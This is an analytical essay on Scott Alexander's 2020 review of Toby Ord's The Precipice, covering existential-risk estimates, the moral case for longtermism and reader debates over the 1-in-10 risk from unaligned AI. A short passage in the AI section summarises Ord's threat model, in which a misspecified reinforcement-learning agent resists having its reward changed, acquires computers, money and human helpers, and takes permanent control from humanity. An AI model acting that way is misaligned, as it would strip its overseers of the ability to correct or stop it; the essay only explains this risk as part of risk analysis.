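# Scott Alexander's 2020 Review of Toby Ord's The Precipice

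## The book, the blog and how the review came about

Scott Alexander posted "Book Review: The Precipice" on his blog, Slate Star Codex, at the beginning of April 2020. It reviews Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the events that could permanently end humanity's prospects and what people should do to prevent them. Alexander mostly summarises the book, but he also admires Ord's care with statistics. He remarks on how low most of the risk estimates are for a book meant to make people worry more, though the largest, for artificial intelligence, is 1 in 10. Another blogger, Bayesian Investor, refers readers to Alexander for an "eloquent summary" of the main ideas in his own review of the book, also titled *The Precipice* (2020).

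### Ord and the Precipice

Ord is an Australian-born moral philosopher who was then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. His earlier work was on global poverty. In 2009 he founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and he helped start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good. He writes in an endnote that he has pledged to keep £18,000 a year for himself, adjusted for inflation, and donate the rest. The New York Review of Books reported that he had also signed over the book's advance and royalties to charities that protect the long-term future. He came to the subject of the long-term future late and, by his own account, reluctantly, because it seemed much more abstract than present suffering.

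The book's thesis is that safeguarding humanity's future is "the defining challenge of our time". Ord argues that technology has made people steadily more powerful, while their wisdom, including maturity, foresight and the ability to coordinate, has grown "only falteringly, if at all". Until 1945 the main threats to the whole species were natural ones such as asteroids, and humanity had lasted about 200,000 years, so the danger from those was evidently small. The atomic bomb brought a larger, man-made danger, and Ord expects newer technologies, particularly biotechnology and AI, to add more. He puts the total risk over the next hundred years at around one in six. Humanity could not survive many centuries at that level, so he concludes that this period must be short, ending either because people reduce the risk or because a catastrophe happens.

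"The Precipice" is Ord's name for this period. He pictures travellers who come over a mountain pass and find that the only way on is a crumbling ledge along a cliff. He told Andy Fitch, in an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, that he thinks of the precipice as a dangerous stretch to get across, not an edge to pull back from. The book's introduction, however, talks of pulling "back from the precipice".

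Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Extinction is the obvious case, but Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". His examples for Fitch were a ruined Earth on which people live as foragers for ever, and a global totalitarian regime that nobody can overthrow. The term still excludes many disasters. An asteroid that killed half of all people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild, and Ord explicitly excludes new dark ages that eventually end. He also does not use "humanity" to mean that only people count. In a passage that appears in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he writes that he does not intend to exclude the environment,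 other animals or whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*.

Alexander correctly defines existential risks as disasters that might destroy humanity "or permanently ruin its potential", but then mostly writes as if the term meant everyone dying. This matters little when he discusses why such a disaster would be bad. It matters more when he discusses probabilities, because Ord's one-in-six estimate also includes collapses and dystopias.

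### The blog and the publicist's request

Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist who had run the blog Slate Star Codex since 2013. Along with the forum LessWrong, the blog was a gathering place for the rationalist community, whose members were interested in reasoning under uncertainty and many of whom were also interested in the risks of AI. The blog's reader survey drew 8,171 responses in 2019, according to Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2019* (2019), and 8,043 in 2020, according to its *SSC Survey Results 2020* (2020). These figures are minimums for the readership, since many people read a blog without answering a long questionnaire.

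The survey respondents were not representative of the public. A commenter on the 2020 results compared their choices for the Democratic presidential nomination with national polling averages. Andrew Yang, who campaigned on universal basic income, had the support of 26% of respondents but 4% in the polls, while Joe Biden had 6% of respondents and 28% in the polls. The comparison is rough because, as the commenter noted, the polls seemed to cover likely Democratic primary voters and the survey covered everyone. Alexander could assume that his readers knew the arguments about AI risk, and he writes "You've all read about this one by now" when he reaches the topic.

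Alexander opens the review with a joke that the gods hate true prophets and make their words come true in the most ironic way possible. Ord had spent years warning that the world was unprepared for disasters such as pandemics, and his book came out during one. The pandemic ruled out a promotional tour, the economic collapse stopped people buying books, and the newspapers were covering other things. Alexander explains, "So Ord's PR person asked me to help spread the word."

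The joke exaggerates in two places. The London press did cover the book, with reviews in the Evening Standard, the Spectator and the Sunday Times between 5 and 8 March. And COVID-19 was not really the sort of event the book is about. As Bayesian Investor put it, the pandemics that concern Ord are not the kind "that are as survivable as COVID-19".

Alexander discloses the publicist's request near the top of the review and mentions no payment. He already admired Ord, knew his work on poverty and thought him "amazing at it". None of this makes the praise insincere, and he does have complaints, but the review is best read as a favour from a friendly reviewer.

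Alexander's release date for the book, 3 March 2020, is slightly off. EA Forum's *The Precipice*, the effective altruism forum's reference page on the book, gives 5 March, when the British edition appeared. The American edition followed on 24 March. Giving What We Can's *Toby Ord's book released* fits this, since it announced the book as on sale in Britain and still on preorder in the United States. The review's own date is uncertain by a day. The EA Forum lists 2 April, but the original web address, which appears with the SSC Podcast (2020) reading of 3 April, contains the date 1 April. Time zones may explain the difference, since a post published in America on the evening of 1 April would have reached Britain on 2 April. Either way, the review came out about a week after the American edition.

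Alexander may have worked from an advance copy, because a long passage he quotes about Ord's career differs from the published text in two small ways. In his version, effective altruists use "prudence and reason", where both the British and American editions have "evidence and reason", and Giving What We Can has transformed the lives of "thousands", where both have "tens of thousands".

### The four parts of the review

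The review has four parts, and the first three roughly follow the three parts of the book. Part I is about the moral case. Part II takes the risks in turn, from asteroids and supervolcanoes through nuclear war, climate change and pandemics to AI, with a short passage on dystopias and on whether a collapsed civilisation could rebuild. In part III Alexander explains why people will do too little: everyone would rather someone else paid, a million deaths and a billion deaths feel much the same, and nobody prepares much for things that have not happened within a generation or two. He retells Ord's story of the Manhattan Project physicists who had to work out whether a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, then passes on the book's advice to individuals, funders and governments. The part ends with Ord's idea that humanity, once safe, should spend a few centuries thinking about what it wants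 before it settles the galaxy.

Part IV has Ord's table of estimates and Alexander's reaction to it. Alexander ends with a reworked version of an old joke, in which a professor announces that the sun will explode in five minutes and a terrified student is relieved, having heard "five seconds". In Alexander's reading, the book offers the same kind of relief.

### The moral case

Alexander explains the stakes with his own analogy. Adam and Eve live in a Garden of Eden that has motorcycles, and Eve proposes a race. Adam is willing to risk his own life. But if either of them dies, none of their descendants will ever exist, and there will be no songs, books or moon landings. So perhaps Adam should turn down the race. Perhaps the two of them should even hide in the safest cave they can find instead of going outside.

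The human population has grown roughly five billion-fold from Adam and Eve to today, and Alexander says it could easily do so again if people spread through the galaxy. (Eight billion times five billion is 4 × 10¹⁹, or forty quintillion, consistent with his "quintillions".) People alive today are therefore to their possible descendants roughly what Adam and Eve were to the present population, and ought to be as careful as Adam and Eve should have been. He concludes that maybe considerations on the other side, such as keeping the economy strong while dealing with global warming, are "overwhelmed by the crushing weight of the future".

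Ord does not go that far. He calls safeguarding humanity "a central priority" but says he is not asking people to "drop everything else they hold dear". He does not oppose technology either, because without it natural disasters would eventually wipe out humanity. An early commenter objected to the review's cave passage, arguing that people who want to reach the stars cannot stay in a cave. The reply is evidently Alexander's, since its writer talks about editing the post. He concedes the point and says that Ord wants development to continue, only "very carefully", and that Ord's recommendations are not much more radical than better nuclear disarmament treaties and money for bioweapons watchdogs. He adds, "Maybe I'll take out the passage about the cave," but it is still there.

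Cutting it would not have fixed the analogy, though. Doing nothing is safe for Adam but not for humanity on Ord's ledge, because nuclear arsenals already exist, asteroids keep coming, and standing still only prolongs the exposure to them.

Alexander says that Ord's own metaphor is the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that Ord expects far-future historians to remember the 1900s and 2000s as a "centuries-long" version of it. This seems to run two passages together. Ord opens the book with the crisis as a case history. On 27 October 1962 American warships dropped depth charges to force up a Soviet submarine, B-59, which was out of radio contact. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the flotilla, their agreement would have been enough to fire it, but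 the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would have escalated to nuclear war at 10 to 50 percent. He warns against reading this as the chance of humanity's end, because humanity might well have survived such a war.

Ord mentions historians separately, at the end of the chapter's argument, where he says they will name the present era and then offers his own name for it. The centuries-long missile crisis therefore seems to be Alexander's phrase. It is a good one, and closer to Ord's view than the motorcycle comparison, because people in a missile crisis cannot decline to take part.

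Alexander picks out an argument about "paying it forward" from the book's first sixty pages as an example of what was new to him. Earlier generations kept the Earth safe for the people now living, who can't repay them but can do the same for those who come next. This argument doesn't depend on calculations about quintillions of people, and it would hold for quite a modest future. Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021) praises the book for this sort of argument. Ord draws on obligations to the past, conservatism and virtue ethics, so a reader does not have to be a total utilitarian, someone who wants to maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing, to agree with him.

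Even so, Alexander found the sixty pages "kind of excessive", since there seems to be widespread agreement that everyone dying would be bad. Ord was a graduate student of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who once burst into tears during an interview when the talk turned to suffering in the abstract. Alexander suspects that Ord has a similar temperament, that a million deaths may feel far worse to him than one, and that he wrote the sixty pages to make other people feel this too.

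That may be true of Ord, but Alexander himself gives a simpler answer in part III. If people barely register the difference between a billion deaths and the end of humanity, their agreement that extinction is bad settles little, because the dispute is over how bad it is and compared with what. In *Against Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls Ord's book "fascinating and important" and admits to feeling the pull of caring about the very distant future. He still argues against longtermism, which one can do while taking extinction seriously.

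Alexander has a better case when he complains that Ord put the counterarguments in the appendices. In one appendix, Ord argues against discounting, the practice of giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Discounting would seriously weaken an argument based on the far future, because at 1 percent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. In another, he argues against ethical theories on which future lives do not matter. If those theories are right, preventing trillions of people from ever existing wrongs nobody, and extinction is bad only for the people it kills.

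Ord writes that he was "ruthless" in stripping technical detail and qualifications out of the main text so that it could reach a wide readership, and he advises keen readers in an endnote to keep a second bookmark in the notes. According to The New York Review of Books, the book has some 250 pages of text and another 200 or so of notes and appendices. This arrangement makes the book readable, but a reader who skips the notes and appendices misses the two objections most likely to change the answer.

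Ord also replies to both objections that his case doesn't depend on the far future. He is sympathetic to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. But in a passage that the EA Forum page reproduces, he says that nobody has to approach existential risk that way, since "there is already a strong moral case just from the immediate effects". A catastrophe this century would kill or ruin billions of people, and someone who gives no weight to the unborn still has reason to prevent that. However, if future generations don't count, extinction is only somewhat worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone, and it is harder to say why existential risks deserve separate attention.

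Alexander's review includes none of this. It never uses the word "longtermism", and apart from the sentence on paying it forward, his version of the moral case rests on people who do not exist yet. He even says that humanity should take these risks more seriously than self-preservation alone would justify. A reader who knew the book only through his review would have seen the version of the case that Schwitzgebel rejects.

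## How the review presents and tests Ord's probabilities

How much the moral case matters in practice depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Alexander expected Ord to be alarmist, but Ord rebutted so many bad arguments for worry that Alexander lowered his own estimates. Alexander discusses the risks in prose and, near the end of the review, includes Ord's summary table as an image.

### Ord's table

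The table gives Ord's best guesses at the chance that each source of risk will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The third column here gives the figures from Alexander's own text on Slate Star Codex.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | Figure in Alexander's text |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | under 1 in 150 million (large asteroids only) |
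| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 800 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | none |
| **All natural risks** | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 30 |
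| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | none |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | none |
| **All anthropogenic risks** | 1 in 6 | none |
| **Total** | 1 in 6 | 5 in 6 chance of survival |

"Anthropogenic" means caused by people. The "other" row covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

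Adding up the individual rows gives about 19 percent. That slightly overstates the total, because it double-counts futures in which two of the catastrophes would have happened. If the risks are independent, multiplying the chances of escaping each one gives about an 82 percent chance of escaping them all, which leaves a risk of 18 percent. Ord's 1 in 6 is 16.7 percent, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter.

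Alexander says the most interesting thing to him is "how low most of the numbers are". He is right that most are low, since seven of the eleven individual rows are 1 in 1,000 or lower. Those seven add up to about a third of one percent. The other four rows (AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other risks) make up 98 percent of the sum of all eleven. Alexander gives no figure in his text for unforeseen risks or other risks, which together make up over a quarter of the sum.

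Those two rows also stood out to MichaelA, a researcher working with Convergence Analysis, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020). On Ord's figures, unforeseen risks are about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and the miscellaneous ones 20 times. MichaelA had no strong view on whether that was too high, but thought it might mean that dystopias deserved more attention. (He reproduced the table too, and hoped this was all right for copyright since "all the cool codexes were doing it".)

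### The survival record

Ord's argument about natural risks covers even dangers nobody has discovered. He explains it in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries. If natural risk were 1 percent a century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. At 1 in 2,000 a century, it would be about 37 percent. Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably lower than 1 in 2,000 a century. Alexander gives humanity's age as 100,000 years, half of Ord's figure, and so gets a higher limit of 1 in 1,000.

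Wiblin worried that survivors always have a clean record, however high the risk was. If a thousand planets had people on them and 99 percent were wiped out, the survivors would still think the universe was safe. Ord replied with an argument from Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark. If the risk were 50 percent a century, a species that appeared ten centuries earlier would be about a thousand times likelier to still be around. Observers should therefore expect to find themselves near the earliest possible date. Many planets formed long before the Earth did, which suggests that the risk is lower than that.

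None of this helps estimate the risk from new technology. Nuclear weapons had existed for 75 years when the book came out, and even at a risk of 50 percent a century, humanity would have had about a 60 percent chance of surviving that long. The record is too short to rule out even high risks, so Ord has to look at each technology separately.

Pandemics fall in between. Dense cities and air travel have made natural pandemics more dangerous, while medicine has made them less so, and Ord guesses that these effects roughly cancel out. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics about 300 times higher because somebody might be trying to kill everyone, whereas evolution favours germs that spread, and killing the host only sometimes helps them spread. He attributes little of the risk to accidents with viruses that scientists have made more infectious, because these still differ little from wild ones.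 Alexander thought this part of the book was "kind of rushed".

Seth Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, raises a serious objection to the survival argument itself. Nearly all of those 2,000 centuries passed before there was a civilisation to lose, and an eruption that foragers survived might still bring down a society that relies on global trade and infrastructure. Baum uses a standard formula for the chance of a failure that has not yet happened, which gives 1 in 3*n* per period after *n* periods without one. Two thousand centuries give 1 in 6,000 per century, close to Ord's figure. But civilisation is only about 100 centuries old, so the formula gives 1 in 300 per century for its collapse.

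Ord would say that modern people are harder to wipe out because they live on many continents and grow many crops, whereas humans lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the species' 200,000 years. He would also say that a collapse counts only if it is permanent. Alexander quotes Ord's reasons for expecting recovery: isolated peoples have built civilisations at least seven times, and survivors would have domesticated plants and ruins full of iron. Baum considers Ord's case for recovery brief and cites a longer, less optimistic analysis. The survival record is good evidence about extinction but much weaker evidence about unrecoverable collapse, and Ord's estimates include both.

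### Nuclear war and climate change

These are the two disasters people worry about most, but both get only 1 in 1,000 because killing everyone is hard. Alexander explains that existing nuclear arsenals could destroy many large cities and cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks the sun and crops fail. But the cooling would be worst inland and in temperate regions. Tropical islands, Australia and New Zealand would have a good chance of surviving with enough people to start again.

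That figure leaves out most of what makes war dangerous in Ord's view. He told Wiblin and colleagues that war between great powers effectively adds more than a percentage point of existential risk this century, over ten times his estimate for nuclear war. Such a war could make other catastrophes more likely, for example by pushing countries to build more dangerous weapons. Alexander mentions that one disaster may set off another, but he gives no number for this risk, and a reader could easily think that Ord isn't very worried about war.

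On climate, Alexander reports a worst case of 13 to 20°C of warming by 2300. In that case, summers in San Francisco would sometimes pass 140°F (60°C), but people could move to Greenland. He also notes that temperatures jumped 5°C about fifty million years ago, to 14°C above today's level, without turning the Earth into Venus, though the present warming is faster.

Ord had expected to show that climate change posed hardly any existential risk, but found this harder than he thought. According to a paper in *Nature*, no amount of carbon dioxide could cause a runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans boil away. But scientists are less sure that a "moist greenhouse", with perhaps 40°C of warming, is impossible. Ord remarked that the two are much the same from a layman's point of view. Alexander discusses only the runaway greenhouse, as on Venus, so his account makes the 1 in 1,000 estimate seem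 more reassuring than it was to Ord.

### The discount for model error

Alexander usually penalizes statistics heavily for the possibility of error, which he phrases as "or maybe you're a moron". In 2016, he recalls, many smart people put Donald Trump's chance of winning at 1 percent or far less because they trusted models that were badly wrong. When a model gives a tiny probability, the chance that the model is broken can easily be larger. Suppose a model gives an event a 1 in 10 million chance, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong, and the event has a 10 percent chance of happening if it is. The overall probability is then about 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times the model's estimate.

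Ord is one of "a tiny handful of people" whom Alexander excuses from this penalty. Ord explains the problem to his readers, states his assumptions and adds an allowance for unknown unknowns, so Alexander is happy to take his statistics "at face value".

This seems fair for natural risks, because the survival record limits how wrong the models can be, at least about extinction. It is harder to justify for the four rows that make up nearly all of the total. Ord himself separates the scientific numbers, "the numbers you can stand by", from his subjective estimates. He more or less told Wiblin and colleagues that he had deliberately "cordoned off" those estimates in the table, and he doesn't expect the book's evidence to compel anyone to accept them. The penalty is also unsuitable for a figure like 1 in 30, because a mistake there could just as well mean that the estimate is too high.

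Ord warns in his caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". MichaelA's first reaction was "Only a factor of 3?!" and he thought that uncertainty of more than one order of magnitude might still be reasonable. A commenter replied that one would expect a factor of about 3 from rounding to the nearest power of ten, since the halfway point is the square root of ten, or 3.16. Dividing every estimate in the table by 3 gives a combined risk of about 6 percent, and multiplying every estimate by 3 gives about 47 percent.

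### Eruptions, survival and the human response

Alexander misreports Ord on supervolcanoes. He writes that large ones erupt about once every 80,000 years, "so the risk per century is 1/800". This figure is the chance of an eruption. It can't be the chance of extinction, because humans have already lived through two or three such eruptions at that rate, and a few paragraphs later Alexander puts the risk from all natural disasters together at probably less than 1 in 1,000.

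Ord gives separate probabilities for a supereruption this century (1 in 200) and for an existential catastrophe caused by one (1 in 10,000). By his figures, roughly one supereruption in fifty would be an existential catastrophe. He defines a supereruption as one that releases more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock, a lower threshold than Alexander's for "large" eruptions. The table that Alexander pasted into the review has the correct figure for existential risk.

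For asteroids, the mismatch is reversed. Alexander's 1 in 150 million is the chance that an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth in the next century. Ord's 1 in a million also covers comets, which are harder to see coming.

Alexander makes a more consequential slip after the table, when he says people will be delighted to learn that there is "a 5 in 6 chance the human race will survive until 2120". Ord's 5 in 6 is the chance that humanity gets through the century with its potential intact. Extinction is only one way to lose that potential, so on his view the chance that people still exist in 2120 must be higher than 5 in 6. His definition widens the gap, because he dates a catastrophe from when it can no longer be averted. If warming passed a point of no return in 2090 and civilisation collapsed for good two centuries later, that would count as a catastrophe this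 century, even with billions of people alive in 2120. The mistake is common, and Wiblin made it when he introduced the table to Ord himself as a list of chances of "human extinction".

Alexander also leaves out an assumption that matters a great deal to anyone inclined to be delighted by a 5 in 6 chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Ord's 1 in 6 estimate already allows for people waking up to the danger and acting on it, so the favorable odds depend partly on that effort. If people mostly keep ignoring these risks, his estimate is about 1 in 3. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably remove. He told Wiblin and colleagues that 1 in 3 might in some sense be the better headline, since it shows how much there is to gain from a serious effort. He chose 1 in 6 because "business as usual" is hard to define, while an ordinary probability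 is just the best guess about what will happen.

### Risk over many centuries

To explain why Ord sounds so urgent when most of his numbers are low, Alexander imagines him multiplying the risk by the lives at stake. A one-in-six chance of 10 billion deaths is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A one-in-six chance that hundreds of trillions of people will never exist is an expected loss of tens of trillions. Then the centuries "just keep adding up", until the risk is arbitrarily high.

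The first step repeats the earlier confusion by assuming that every existential catastrophe kills everyone. The second step's figure of hundreds of trillions is thousands of times smaller than the "quintillions" of future people mentioned earlier in the review, though either number is big enough for his purpose. The third step, which has the largest consequences, depends on the risk staying high century after century, but Ord's estimate covers only the next hundred years.

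If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving four centuries would be (5/6)⁴, or 48 percent. That may be the wrong way to treat AI, which could be largely a one-time risk. Suppose AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving this century, a 40 percent chance of arriving later, and a 20 percent chance of causing disaster in either case. The total risk from AI for all time is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 18 percent.

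If AI is counted only once, the chance of survival falls more slowly. The other risks in Ord's table come to nearly 9 percent a century. If those stayed constant and AI added a one-time risk of 18 percent, the chance of surviving four centuries would be about 57 percent and would keep falling towards zero.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows that a constant risk has an odd effect on the moral case. He starts from a simple model, which he credits to Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of this century is then *v*(1 − *r*), that of the next is *v*(1 − *r*)², and so on, which adds up to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the whole future. At Ord's risk of 1 in 6, that equals the value of only five centuries.

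Now suppose that somebody removes this century's risk completely. This makes a difference in the one case in six where humanity would have died, and there it saves this century plus an average of five more. The gain is therefore a sixth of six centuries, or one century. It is the same at any level of risk, because doubling the risk doubles the chance that the rescue was needed but halves the length of the future it saves.

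One century of human life is still worth a lot, but it is not the "crushing weight of the future", and Thorstad finds it hard to recover a value that large while the risk stays high. Assuming that each century is better than the last helps a little. If value grows with the square of time and risk is constant, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century at a risk of 20 percent, and about five million times at 0.02 percent. Reducing the risk in all future centuries at once does not help enough either. With risk starting at 20 percent, a permanent 90 percent cut is worth 45 centuries.

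Removing this century's risk is worth much more if the risk is high now and very low later. Thorstad calls the idea that risk will follow this pattern the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. If the risk is 1 in 6 per century for three centuries and then drops to 1 in 10,000, Ord's figure for natural risks, removing this century's risk is worth about 1,160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasted fifty centuries, the gain would be little more than one century, because humanity would be very unlikely to reach the safe period.

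So a great deal depends on whether the risk will fall. Ord's argument that the Precipice must be short shows only that the risk must have fallen if humanity lasts. Thorstad considers the claim that it will fall poorly supported.

Ord does have some positive reasons. He expects AI and biotechnology to give visible warnings as they mature, including near misses that people can't ignore, and he thinks the case for caution can persuade almost everyone. Asteroid tracking is also a precedent. Scientists proposed only in 1980 that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and astronomers have since tracked nearly all the big ones, with support from both parties in the US Congress. But when Koehler asked whether other risks might be handled the same way, Ord said he was "not that optimistic". He thought the asteroid researchers had been lucky, because a comet hit Jupiter and two Hollywood films came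 out at about the right time.

Ord may not need to be confident. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that the stakes remain vast unless there is almost no chance of reducing the risk to near zero. In the example above, even a 1 percent chance of reaching safety after three centuries would be worth more than eleven centuries. This seems right, though it makes the argument depend on a small chance of an enormous benefit, which many people distrust. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests instead that a constant risk might be well below 0.1 percent a year. That would also allow a long future, but Ord can't use this defence because his estimate for this century is nearly twice as high as 0.1 percent a year would imply.

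### Baum's objection to the numbers

Baum (2022) was less impressed by Ord's statistics than Alexander was. In his review for *Risk Analysis*, he calls *The Precipice* an "excellent contribution" and praises its scholarship and readability. But he says Ord errs in how he uses quantitative risk analysis, in concentrating on only the most extreme catastrophes and in strongly believing that civilisation is resilient. He also wanted more on how to manage the risks.

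These complaints are connected, because if civilisation is more fragile than Ord thinks, a disaster that kills half of humanity could lead to permanent collapse. His figures for nuclear war, climate change and volcanoes would then all be too low, by much more than his factor of 3.

Baum had already debated with other researchers how to quantify such risks. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept his point that more rigorous methods tend to be less accessible, but they think the field could easily improve both rigour and accessibility. Ord's defence of giving probabilities is more basic. He felt it would be "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book about these risks and only call them serious, because a reader couldn't tell whether that meant one in a million or something much higher.

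Alexander makes a similar argument in his comments. He writes that people have to act or not act, and either choice implies some view of the odds. Numbers allow finer distinctions than "likely" and "unlikely" and, unlike those words, can be multiplied. If Joe Biden has a 90 percent chance of the nomination, Trump has a 70 percent chance of beating him, and new tax cuts have a 50 percent chance after that, the chance of all three is about 32 percent.

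Chris Smith, the commenter Alexander was answering, agreed that this works where people have some experience to go on. But he argued that the first person to make fire, who lit it in ignorance, could not have put a meaningful probability on a second fire burning down the whole world, or on fire some day producing terrible weapons. Smith's example fits Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks very well, and Alexander's argument doesn't make that figure better founded. Still, writing down a number makes it possible to catch mistakes. Alexander gave the supervolcano risk as 1 in 800, and nobody could have told that this figure was wrong if he had just called the risk "low".

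## The 1 in 10 for unaligned AI

Unaligned AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total risk. Alexander gives it about 110 words of his own, less than half of what he gives climate change, which Ord thinks is a hundred times less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. He assumes readers know the arguments and skips the details. He gives two reasons why AI looks like a serious risk. The technology is new, so humanity's long survival doesn't show that we would survive it. And an AI might be actively trying to kill everyone, so people on remote islands, who would probably survive a nuclear war, would be less safe. He then reports Ord's 1 in 10 estimate, says it comes from the usual arguments and sources, and quotes three paragraphs from the book.

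Those two reasons explain why the risk from AI could be high, but not why it should be 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000. Alexander said earlier that he would take Ord's statistics at face value, largely because they rarely depend on any assumption shakier than that asteroids will keep hitting the Earth at the same rate. The AI estimate depends on much shakier assumptions, but he repeats it without comment.

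He also leaves out how Ord thinks the catastrophe would happen. Ord writes that one of the leading routes to general AI combines deep learning, in which a network of simulated neurons learns from examples, with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Nobody knows how to write human values into the reward. An agent with a slightly wrong reward would have reason to resist any attempt to change it, and to acquire computers, money and human helpers that would help it earn more reward. If the agent were better than people at nearly everything, they might be unable to stop it, and humanity could permanently lose control of its future.

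### How the quotation got there

The long quotation seems to be a late addition. A commenter called Bugmaster complained that the numbers made no sense. Bugmaster argued that people know asteroids hit the Earth, roughly how often, and what happens when they do, but know almost nothing about general AI, which has never existed. Yet Ord rates AI as 100,000 times more dangerous than asteroids (1 in 10 against 1 in 1,000,000). Bugmaster asked whether a demonic invasion, which nobody has ever seen either, should then get a probability of 1 in 2.

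Alexander replied in the comment where he also offered to remove the cave passage. He pasted in Ord's three paragraphs, called them an "unusually eloquent description" of Bayesian reasoning, and said he might add them to the main post. The post now includes them, so its first readers evidently had only Alexander's 110 words.

### Ord's reasoning

To estimate the probability of an unprecedented event, Ord prefers to start from an overall impression and then adjust it. Many people instead start from a tiny probability and raise it only when they get a lot of hard evidence. Ord says the two methods converge when there is plenty of evidence, but not when there is little.

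Suppose one person starts at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in a million. Both then see evidence that is ten times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. The first person should move to about 53 percent, and the second only to about 1 in 100,000. If the evidence were a billion times more likely, both would end up nearly certain. For AI, Ord agrees that the evidence is "far from watertight", so the final estimate depends heavily on the starting point.

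This is why Alexander's remark about Bayesian reasoning doesn't settle much. Bayes' rule describes how to update a prior but not which prior to start with, so somebody who starts at 1 in a million can follow it perfectly. Bugmaster made roughly this point in reply, saying that with a high enough prior you can reach any conclusion.

Next, Ord adopts the "expert community" estimate of about a 1 in 2 chance that somebody will develop AI agents better than humans at almost every task within a century. In the survey behind this estimate, researchers on average gave a 50 percent chance that AI would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but when the question was about every *occupation*, their average didn't reach 50 percent until 2138. Ord mentions the second result in a note. His 1 in 2 by about 2120 is a reasonable compromise between the two.

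Ord gives no number for the last step, writing only that "we shouldn't be shocked" if agents that outperform people across the board inherit the future. But a total risk of 1 in 10 and a 1 in 2 chance of developing such AI imply a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if it is developed. His estimates allow for people responding to the danger, so this is the risk that remains after they have tried to make AI safe.

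Bugmaster at first took the 1 in 2 for the chance of disaster and wondered why so little evidence had lowered it to 1 in 10. Two other commenters pointed out the mistake, which is easy to make because the quotation includes the experts' step but leaves readers to work out Ord's.

### The objections in the comments

A commenter called Briefling didn't trust the experts. People who expect AI to be a big deal are more likely to go into the field, and once there they have an incentive to say so, because it keeps the field "sexy and prosperous". Briefling had no better method to offer, though. One could count how often long-shot technologies have succeeded, but it is hard to say whether the list should include examples like alchemy or the moon landing.

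Another commenter defended the experts by citing nuclear weapons and computers, saying specialists knew fairly early that these technologies were possible and roughly what was missing. The comparison is only partly convincing. As someone else replied, physicists in the 1930s were learning the basic reactions, whereas nobody in 2020 knew the basic mechanism of general intelligence. Even Fermi doubted in 1939 that a chain reaction was possible, less than four years before his team built a reactor.

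bholly, one of the two who had corrected Bugmaster, accepted the 1 in 2 for the sake of argument and called the 1 in 5 "laughable", given how many different technologies might count as general AI. Something like 1 in 100 was "more believable". That would bring the total down to 1 in 200. The objection has some force, but Ord's 1 in 2 is about agents that beat humans at almost everything, which is narrower than "general AI" often is. A looser definition makes the AI likelier and the disaster less likely, so both numbers have to use the same one.

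Ord answers people like bholly elsewhere in the book. He says that his disagreement with someone who put the risk at 1 in 100 would be smaller than it looks, because it doesn't take much evidence to move a person from that figure to his 1 in 10. The arithmetic is right. Evidence 11 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't would move someone from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and someone starting at 1 in 200 would need evidence about 22 times as likely. But equally modest evidence against the danger would move Ord down to 1 in 100.

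Ord's passage explains why he doesn't start near zero, but not why AI should be treated differently from demons. Another commenter explained this better, pointing out that many people are trying to build more capable AI, while nobody is doing anything to make asteroid strikes or demonic invasions more likely. In 1850 nobody had flown a powered aeroplane or had a workable plan for one, and Bugmaster's method would have given aeroplanes the same low probability as demons.

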